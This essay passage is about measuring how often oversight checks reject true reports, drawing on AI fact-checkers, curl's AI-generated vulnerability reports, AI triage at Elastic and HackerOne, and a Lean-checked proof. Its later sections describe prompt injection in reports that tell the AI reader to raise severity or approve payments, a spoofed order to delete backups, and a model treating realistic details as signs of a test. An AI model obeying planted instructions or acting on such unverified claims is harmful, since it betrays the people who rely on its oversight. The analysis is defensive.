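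The 85.2% also leaves out planets that the search missed and that therefore never reached the Robovetter. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) treats the two stages separately. If the search found half of all planets and the Robovetter kept 85% of those, the whole system would find about 43%.

### Comparing two reviews

If an organisation has kept its rejected reports, two people can independently search them for true ones. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many true reports both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals that they catch, mark and release.

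Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 true reports and the second finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 60. If that reviewer also found half of all the true reports, there must be 100:

total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives an estimated total of 99.

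Both reviewers must also be right about the reports they call true. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that ecologists never catch again. Ghosts add to the counts but not to the overlap, so the estimate is too high.

For surprising reports, the formula is more likely to underestimate the number missed instead, because two reviewers tend to find the same things implausible. Suppose there are 100 true reports, 50 ordinary and 50 strange, and each reviewer recognises 90% of the ordinary ones but only 10% of the strange ones. Each finds 50, and about 41 of these are the same, so together they find about 59. The formula gives a total of 61, which implies that they missed about two, when they actually missed 41, nearly all of them strange.

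This cannot be detected from the result alone. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete records to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. In one simulation, two of the records lost slightly more of the actions that the third could not record. When this extra loss was 20%, the 95% range contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than it was without the extra loss.

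It is therefore better to choose two reviewers who will make different mistakes than two with the same expertise. For weather records, one reviewer could compare each reading with nearby stations while the other reads the observers' original forms.

### From a count to a cost

The next step after estimating how many true reports a check rejects is to estimate how much harm each rejection does. This often depends on how soon the truth comes out anyway. NASA's flagged ozone readings were still useful when its scientists noticed them, eight or nine months after the satellite made the measurements, but a blocked payment for a house may be too late if it is released the next morning.

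Suppose the 3,000 honest payments in the earlier example break down as follows.

| What happened to the customer | Payments | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid another way within the hour | 2,500 | $4 | $10,000 |
| Gave up the purchase | 480 | $25 | $12,000 |
| Missed a deadline, such as for a house deposit | 20 | $1,900 | $38,000 |

The total is $60,000, or $20 per honest payment. The same check stopped about 7,000 frauds, worth $1.4 million at $200 each, so the bank should keep it. But 20 payments account for almost two-thirds of the harm, and a phone call before refusing a house deposit would prevent most of that.

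The random sample of 100 would probably have missed this, because it had an 82% chance of containing none of those 20 payments. A bank can improve the odds by releasing or investigating large and urgent payments more often and weighting the results. Deng's framework similarly reports both the number and the value of the affected payments.

The measurement should also record whom each error harms. In D'Amour's lending example, a bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts, but a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant and isn't recorded. The lender has the data needed to measure wrong refusals but the least reason to do it, so regulators have good reason to require it.

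### Reporting losses by degree of surprise

Imagine that injection tests on a weather network gave these results for a million true readings.

| Distance from normal (standard deviations) | True readings | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 999,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 4 to 6 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Over 6 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The check is useless for studying record heat, even though the overall rate is only 0.03%. Anyone who runs a plausibility check should publish a table like this. They should choose the bands before seeing the results and give an uncertainty range for each figure, since the bottom row will always have the fewest cases.

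### When releasing cases would be wrong

Investigating a rejected report is usually harmless. A weather service can study a random sample of rejected readings without using them in a forecast, and Michigan could have had people check a random sample of its fraud findings before taking anyone's money. The ethical problem arises when the only way to find out whether a report is true is to act on it, and acting might hurt someone.

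Manapat explains that when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent purchase, the shop usually loses the money. If a payment company tests its own software by letting through purchases that are probably fraudulent, it should cover the shop's losses.

Compensation isn't enough when the risk is death or serious injury. No hospital should fill a random selection of prescriptions that its software has blocked as dangerous. Doctors also can't give every healthy-looking person an invasive test, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out, so they sometimes wait to see whether the person falls ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 people with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. The researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. Follow-up is easier on patients,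 but a scan that missed a clot will be counted as a correct negative if the clot clears up unnoticed, so the scan may look more accurate than it is.

A lender can instead compare two acceptable policies. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to loan officers with strict rules and another 1,000 to officers with more lenient ones. The strict officers approve 600 loans, of which 570 are repaid, and the lenient officers approve 700, of which 650 are repaid. Both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers, so the strict rules wrongly refuse about 80 more of them per 1,000 applicants and prevent 20 defaults. D'Amour explains that this comparison works even though nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The comparison doesn't measure how many good borrowers both sets of rules refuse.

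If software has never made real decisions, the data give only a range of possible results for it. If it would approve 100 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid.

Researchers can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can prevent anyone from learning whether the patient would have recovered. Using these judgments is better than leaving such patients out, but they have the same weakness as the reviews of NOAA's flagged readings. An expert who thinks a recovery is implausible will probably agree with a check that ruled it out.

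### Events too rare to sample

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that a few successes can prove little. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. That scan had missed a set of transcripts from exercises with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

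Finding four out of four incidents is only weak evidence that a search misses few of them. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search finds at least about 47% of them, because a search that finds 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). To show at the same confidence level that it finds at least 95%, the search would have to find 59 out of 59.

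The four weren't a random sample either. Earlier searches had found them, so they may be easier to find than most, and all four came from exercises built by the same outside company. An incident of a different kind could be much harder to detect.

Random sampling would hardly help. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people read a random 3,000 of these and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow for as many as 470,000 incidents.

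An injection test would be more useful. Anthropic could plant realistic transcripts of many kinds of incident among the real ones, including some with few obvious signs of internet access, and count how many each stage of the search missed.

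## How should AI oversight weigh implausibility against evidence?

Anthropic's search of its transcripts is an example of an oversight layer, a set of automated checks that decide which reports, claims or actions to accept, block or pass to a person. Some of these checks are AI models. Companies and volunteers now use them to judge news stories, reports of software flaws and mathematical proofs. Surprising claims of these kinds used to be mostly false, and people could safely ignore many of them. That is less true now, partly because AI systems produce so many of the claims.

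### Fact-checkers that only meet falsehoods

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), by DeVerna and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which people saw news headlines along with ChatGPT's opinion of whether each was true. ChatGPT correctly labelled about 90% of the false headlines, but it called about a fifth of the true ones false and was unsure about most of the other true ones. Its opinions did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks by humans did.

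That model is long out of date, and current chatbots can search the web. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six of them about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

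All 15 stories were false, so the test rewarded denial, as did the earlier tests that used only false premises. The scoring also favoured quick denials. An answer that began uncertainly but later reached the right conclusion counted as "muddled", and NPR treated muddled answers as failures. But an uncertain opening may be the best answer available in the first hours after a real but astonishing event.

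How much this matters depends on how often people's questions rest on false premises. Suppose a chatbot rejects 75% of false premises and 5% of true ones. If half of all questions rest on a false premise, 94% of its denials will be correct. If only one question in 20 does, more than half of its denials will be wrong. A test like NPR's measures how often a chatbot rejects false premises, but not how often it rejects true ones.

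The British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned several models over five months in 2026 and listed 39 major errors. In most of them, a model accepted a fake or misidentified a real image. In at least four, a model denied something true. For example, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, and a Gemini model said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, then repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published its article. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. We can't tell from these figures which kind of error is more common in ordinary use, because Full Fact asked only about claims it was already checking, and most of those were false.

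The more encouraging answers in the NPR test were based on where a claim came from. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Checking the source is better than judging how likely the petition sounds, but it requires good sources for comparison. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce, and those sources are scarcest when news has just broken.

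### Vulnerability reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small team checks each report. From 2019 the project also paid rewards for real flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's founder Daniel Stenberg describes what happened when people began using chatbots to write reports. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", which typically described flaws that didn't exist. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours, and some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

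In May 2025, Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop, and said the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). On that evidence, treating signs of AI as a reason to reject a report would have been reasonable.

Dismissing reports because they were made with AI would have become a bad rule within months. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, people using AI tools had found all three flaws that curl was then waiting to announce. Low-quality AI reports were still arriving, though. In the following week curl received 12 reports through HackerOne, the platform it used, and none had been confirmed, according to Stenberg's next email (20 December 2025).

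| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One Anthropic scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to another site. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. The reports it received after that were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed as flaws slightly above its level in 2024, before the slop. Ending the rewards may have driven away some careless reporters, but when someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

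Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day. A team that receives two reports a week, 5% of them valid, would find one real flaw about every ten weeks, compared with about one a week if it received seven reports and 15% were valid. By November, curl had confirmed 81 real flaws in 2026, as many as its rewards programme had found in its first six years.

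So many of the reports were true that a better filter for false ones would not have solved this problem. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says they felt immediate relief, but nobody knows whether the pause left users exposed to an attack. In mid-September, an Anthropic employee using the company's automated scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on 14 October. Stenberg says all recent reports involve AI, so a ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded all of them, including this one.

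The November scan shows why "rejected" is too crude a label. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's tool claimed 45 vulnerabilities. The team agreed with five and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so its suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about. Although 89% of the reports were wrong to claim a vulnerability, 91% identified a real problem. A filter trained only on whether the vulnerability claims were correct would learn to discard useful bug reports.

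### Using AI to screen AI-written reports

Companies that receive too many flaw reports to review by hand are training AI models to read them first. In the first half of 2026, the software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports, each of which takes an engineer 30 to 60 minutes to review. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that reviews a report for about $2. A Claude model examines the report in eight stages, then a second AI review assesses it independently before receiving the first one's conclusions. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes to an engineer. The system may also try to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine.

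Elastic says its system agrees with human engineers 85% of the time. High agreement alone doesn't show that a system can recognise valid reports. At curl, where maintainers confirm only 15% of reports, a program that rejected every report would also agree with them about 85% of the time. Elastic's system does accept some reports, and on a test sample, engineers had also accepted 68% of the ones it accepted. But Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the system rejected, which someone reporting a true but odd finding would want to know. Elastic does say that the system was initially too sceptical about cross-site scripting, a common website flaw.

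Elastic also treated the engineers' past decisions as the right answers, which has the same weakness as NOAA's reviews of flagged readings. *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026) lists AI analysers that dismiss valid reports among the problems AI has brought.

Elastic's system receives only reports that HackerOne's AI has passed. As with Kepler's two-stage search, figures for the second stage therefore leave out anything valid that the first stage removed. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports on its platform. They close obvious spam and duplicates automatically, but a person reviews the case if the reporter adds a comment. This corrects some mistakes with little effort, at least until AI tools begin to contest every closure.

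### Claimed proofs of famous problems

Mathematicians have long ignored most claimed solutions to famous problems. Aaronson says in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* that reading them all would leave no time for anything else, so a paper must first cross a "plausibility threshold". *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (experimentalmath.info, 2011) recommends similar screening and cites failed claims about the P versus NP and Collatz problems. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers appear every year, and almost all are wrong.

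AI has made this kind of screening less reliable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible-sounding filler. A wrong AI proof may look right throughout, without the signs of error that often appear on the first page of an amateur's.

It also made much stronger evidence available. Lean is a programming language in which people, or AI models, write out a proof in so much detail that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it, after four checks:

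1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

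These checks cover the main ways a computer-checked proof can be wrong. Commenters on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought bugs in Lean were rare and an incorrectly written statement was a likelier source of error. One worried that a swarm of AI agents might find and exploit a bug. That is a good reason to use several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to exist in all the others. But people have to examine the statement itself, because every checker would correctly accept a proof of an incorrectly written statement. Quanta Magazine makes this point in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

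Such evidence can overcome a very low prior. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose about one in a thousand claimed proofs is correct, and a correct proof passes every test.

| Evidence | Share of wrong proofs that would have it | Odds that the proof is right |
|---|---|---|
| The author is confident | all | 1 to 1,000 |
| An expert reads for an afternoon and finds no mistake | 1 in 10 | 1 to 100 |
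| One proof checker accepts it | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Several checkers accept it and experts confirm the statement | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

The fame of the problem affects the prior probability that a proof is correct, but it doesn't affect whether the proof checker Lean accepts a false step. Lean applies the same rules to the Riemann hypothesis as to 2 + 2 = 4, whereas a human reader who knows that a claim is probably wrong will read it differently. Other fields lack a checker that is unaffected by the prior.

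A second proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in ordinary mathematical writing, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Anyone who judged the two proofs by plausibility alone would have rejected both.

The certificate also covers only what the checkers examined. Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a family of related functions. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the communities had certified the ordinary version but not yet the generalised one.

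### Counting implausibility once

In Bayes' rule, the prior odds already account for a claim's implausibility. If an oversight layer also discounts the evidence because the claim seemed unlikely, it counts the implausibility twice. It should therefore estimate the prior and the strength of the evidence separately, and whoever assesses the evidence should try to ignore how likely the claim seemed beforehand.

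Suppose the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 100 and the evidence is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds after the evidence should be 10 to 1. But if a reviewer thinks "this can't be right" and lowers that factor to 50, the odds become only 1 to 2, and the oversight layer rejects a claim it should have accepted. Mythos 5 did something similar when it treated realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation.

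Elastic's system keeps implausibility and evidence partly separate. It has data on how often the company has accepted each category of report, and it requires stronger evidence in categories where reports are usually wrong, but it never rejects a report for its category alone. HackerOne's *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes a tool that shows an estimate of how likely a report is to be valid, next to the evidence for and against it. A reviewer can then see whether a low estimate comes from bad evidence or only from the kind of claim.

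The double reading is cheap when software does it. Elastic's whole analysis, including the independent review, costs $0.50 to $1.15 a report. It roughly doubles the work for people, so it makes sense for them to reserve it for claims that would matter if true.

Elastic's use of its acceptance rates has a subtler problem. Its examples of results that need extra scrutiny are all acceptances that look too generous, but an unusually harsh rejection also deserves a second look, as the South Pole's normal-looking ozone readings did.

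### What a second look costs

If a claim seems implausible, that is a good reason to check it further before rejecting it. The objection is that nobody has the time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 150 are valid. Its AI triage rejects 700, including 30 valid ones, and an engineer takes 45 minutes to read a report. For $3 per report, which is within the range of Elastic's costs, a program can try to reproduce the flaw described in each rejected report. It succeeds for 20 of the 30 valid reports and wrongly supports 40 of the 670 invalid ones.

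| What happens to the 700 rejected reports | Engineers' time | Computing cost | Valid reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 30 |
| The program tests them all and engineers read the 60 it supports | 45 hours | $2,100 | 10 |
| Engineers read them all | 525 hours | none | none, if they make no mistakes |

The middle option takes a little over two hours of an engineer's time for each valid report it recovers. That is well worth it if the flaw would let someone steal customers' data, but less clearly so for the trivial flaws that make up most of curl's list. The company should therefore start with the reports that would be most serious if true. HackerOne seems to do this. In October it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, even though its volume was near a record.

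The best further checks don't depend on anyone's sense of what is likely. For software, one such check is a working demonstration of the flaw, which is roughly equivalent to a Lean file for a theorem. It is weaker, because a demonstration can succeed without revealing a vulnerability. Elastic confirms about half of the reported flaws it tries to reproduce, and many of the rest come from old versions or from features that work as intended.

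An organisation can also ask claimants to supply the demonstration. This moves most of the work to them, and Stenberg says AI tools have reduced a difficult task to a prompt or two. But it would exclude people who have seen a program fail once and can't reproduce the failure. I would accept their reports at low priority.

### Recording reasons and watching for surges

An oversight layer should record why it rejected something, and distinguish "contradicted by the evidence" from "no evidence found" or "not examined". Recording only "rejected" leaves the reason ambiguous, as the question marks at Three Mile Island did.

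A triage system at the software company Splunk follows a version of this rule. Nitu explains in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that calling a report a false positive or a duplicate requires proof. If the proof is missing or conflicting, the report stays "incomplete". Nitu also counts how often people later reopen cases or change the verdict, which requires a record.

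The drawback is a growing number of incomplete cases, each of which a person must eventually review. Manual triage of one report at Splunk takes two or three hours. At that rate, 20 incomplete cases a week would take 40 to 60 hours, though the work may go faster because the system should already have gathered much of the evidence.

Reporters also benefit from knowing why their reports were labelled invalid, because an honest reporter can then supply what is missing. *From Reviewers' Lens*, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, points out that little research has tried to give people this explanation. A detailed reason can also help a dishonest reporter write a better fake, so it may be better for an oversight layer to keep the detailed reason in its own files and give the reporter a shorter one.

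Records also make it possible to notice a sudden rise in rejections, which is how NASA's scientists say they spotted the ozone hole. A rise in one topic usually won't show in the total, so it helps to count rejections by topic. Suppose a chatbot rejects the premises of 10,000 questions a day, and normally only two of those are about Venezuela. On the morning that US forces captured Maduro, another 60 rejections would have been hard to notice in the total but obvious in the count for Venezuela. A single web search would then have confirmed the capture.

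Someone has to investigate each alarm. If a layer watches 1,000 topics and each alarm is set to go off by chance once in 1,000 days, it will produce about one false alarm a day. At half an hour each, that is three or four hours of work a week. A surge shows only that something has changed and that the old prior may no longer apply. It isn't evidence that the claim is true, because a successful hoax will also produce a surge.

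### When the base rate changes

The same evidence can support a different conclusion a year later if the share of valid reports has changed. Suppose a report to curl contains evidence that is six times as likely if the flaw is real than if it isn't. In early 2025, when 5% of reports were valid, that report would have had a 24% chance of being right. By April 2026, when about 15% were valid, it would have had a 51% chance.

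Mathematics changed even faster. In July 2026, Fortune reported Buzzard's view that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. That summer, Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Both statements were reasonable at the time, but a screening rule based on them would have been badly out of date by 20 November.

A layer needs current figures for this, and it can't get them from its own rejections without investigating some, for instance a random sample. A small sample may not be enough. Elastic first adjusted its system on 300 old reports and thought the rules worked well, but when it ran the system on all 3,300, it found failures in whole categories that the smaller sample had barely included.

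Updating the layer's base rates automatically after every verdict would let attackers influence it. Someone could send hundreds of false reports about one part of a program, wait until the layer rates such reports as worthless, and then exploit a real flaw there. Elastic lists this kind of manipulation as a threat, and its system doesn't currently learn from the reports it processes. Nitu's system doesn't retrain itself after each ticket either, because people review the lessons first. This delay leaves the base rates somewhat out of date, so the layer should show when someone last revised them.

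### Hoaxes and floods

The strongest case for an oversight layer that treats surprising reports with suspicion is that some people lie to it on purpose. Unlike a faulty thermometer, a fraudster learns which false reports get through. If an AI agent believed every well-documented surprise, propagandists would supply the documents, and anyone who wanted to misuse the agent would tell it about an emergency. Attackers choose which false reports to make, so q(x) in the earlier formula is high for the claims most useful to them. A surprising report that comes with a request for money, access or secrecy deserves more suspicion than an equally improbable one that comes with no request.

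False instructions are a separate danger because they can work even if the layer accepts none of the report's claims. A report might, for example, tell the AI model reading it to raise the severity or approve a payment. Nitu's rule is to treat a report as evidence and never as an instruction. Elastic assumes that the model will sometimes follow such instructions anyway, so it gives the model no power to send messages or approve anything outside the system. This protection reduces accuracy very little, because it doesn't require the model to discount the report's claims about the world.

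But an attacker can also exploit suspicion by sending false alarms that lead a layer to reject real ones, even if it never accepts a false one. Suppose a layer receives 100 alarms a month, 15 of them real, and an attacker adds 900 false ones. The share of real alarms falls from 15% to 1.5%. If the layer uses that share as its prior, it will need evidence nearly 12 times as strong to accept a real alarm. People who read the alarms at 45 minutes each would need 750 hours instead of 75. They would probably also miss more of the real ones, as radiologists do when cancers are rare.

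The people who buried curl in slop didn't mean to, and many seem to have thought they were helping. Even so, Stenberg compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a computer with requests.

Keeping a separate base rate for each source is a partial defence. Established reporters then keep their 15% base rate, and the flood lowers only the rate for new accounts. Bans and damaged reputations did little at curl because people could open another account. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before submitting to programmes that pay rewards. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open.

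All of these defences count against newcomers and people who need to stay anonymous, some of whom will have true reports. The layer can limit the loss by reading a random sample from the low-priority pile. If the pile holds 900 reports, reading 5% of them would take about 34 hours a month. The sample would probably miss any particular true report, but it would show whether the pile was still as worthless as assumed.

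Another way to cope with the volume of reports is to let more people assess them. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that anyone can help. Attackers can read these reports too, which gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix comes out. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws and keeps reports of serious ones private.

### When to veto

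Some actions are so harmful if the claim behind them is false that a layer should block them outright until someone confirms it. Suppose an AI agent receives a message, apparently from a manager, that intruders have infected the company's backups and it must delete them at once. Wrongly deleting them would cost $1 million. Waiting an hour to phone the manager would cost $5,000 if the message is genuine. By the same reasoning as for bank payments, the agent should act immediately only if the chance that the message is genuine is above

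1,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 + 5,000) = 99.5%

A message alone will almost never justify that much confidence, and neither will the agent's reasoning about it. So a flat rule against deleting backups without confirmation is better than asking the agent to weigh each case, and it is harder to talk the agent into breaking the rule.

The calculation changes if the harm from waiting is also irreversible. If an hour's delay would cost $1 million too, the threshold falls to 50%, and a veto is no longer the safe choice. The silence after Air France 447's stall warning stopped, for example, was itself dangerous. In such cases the layer should look for a reversible step. The agent could disconnect the backups from the network, which would stop the intruders and leave the data intact.

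A veto should block the action but leave open whether the claim is true. The agent can refuse to delete anything and still tell the security team that the backups may be infected. Elastic and Splunk both set roughly this limit. Their systems can record a verdict internally, but a person decides what to tell the reporter and whether to pay.

Reviewing requests takes time, and people who approve dozens of harmless ones a day may stop reading them, as doctors do with some drug alerts. It is better to require approval only for a short list of actions, such as deleting data, sending money or attacking a computer system, and to name a person who can answer quickly.
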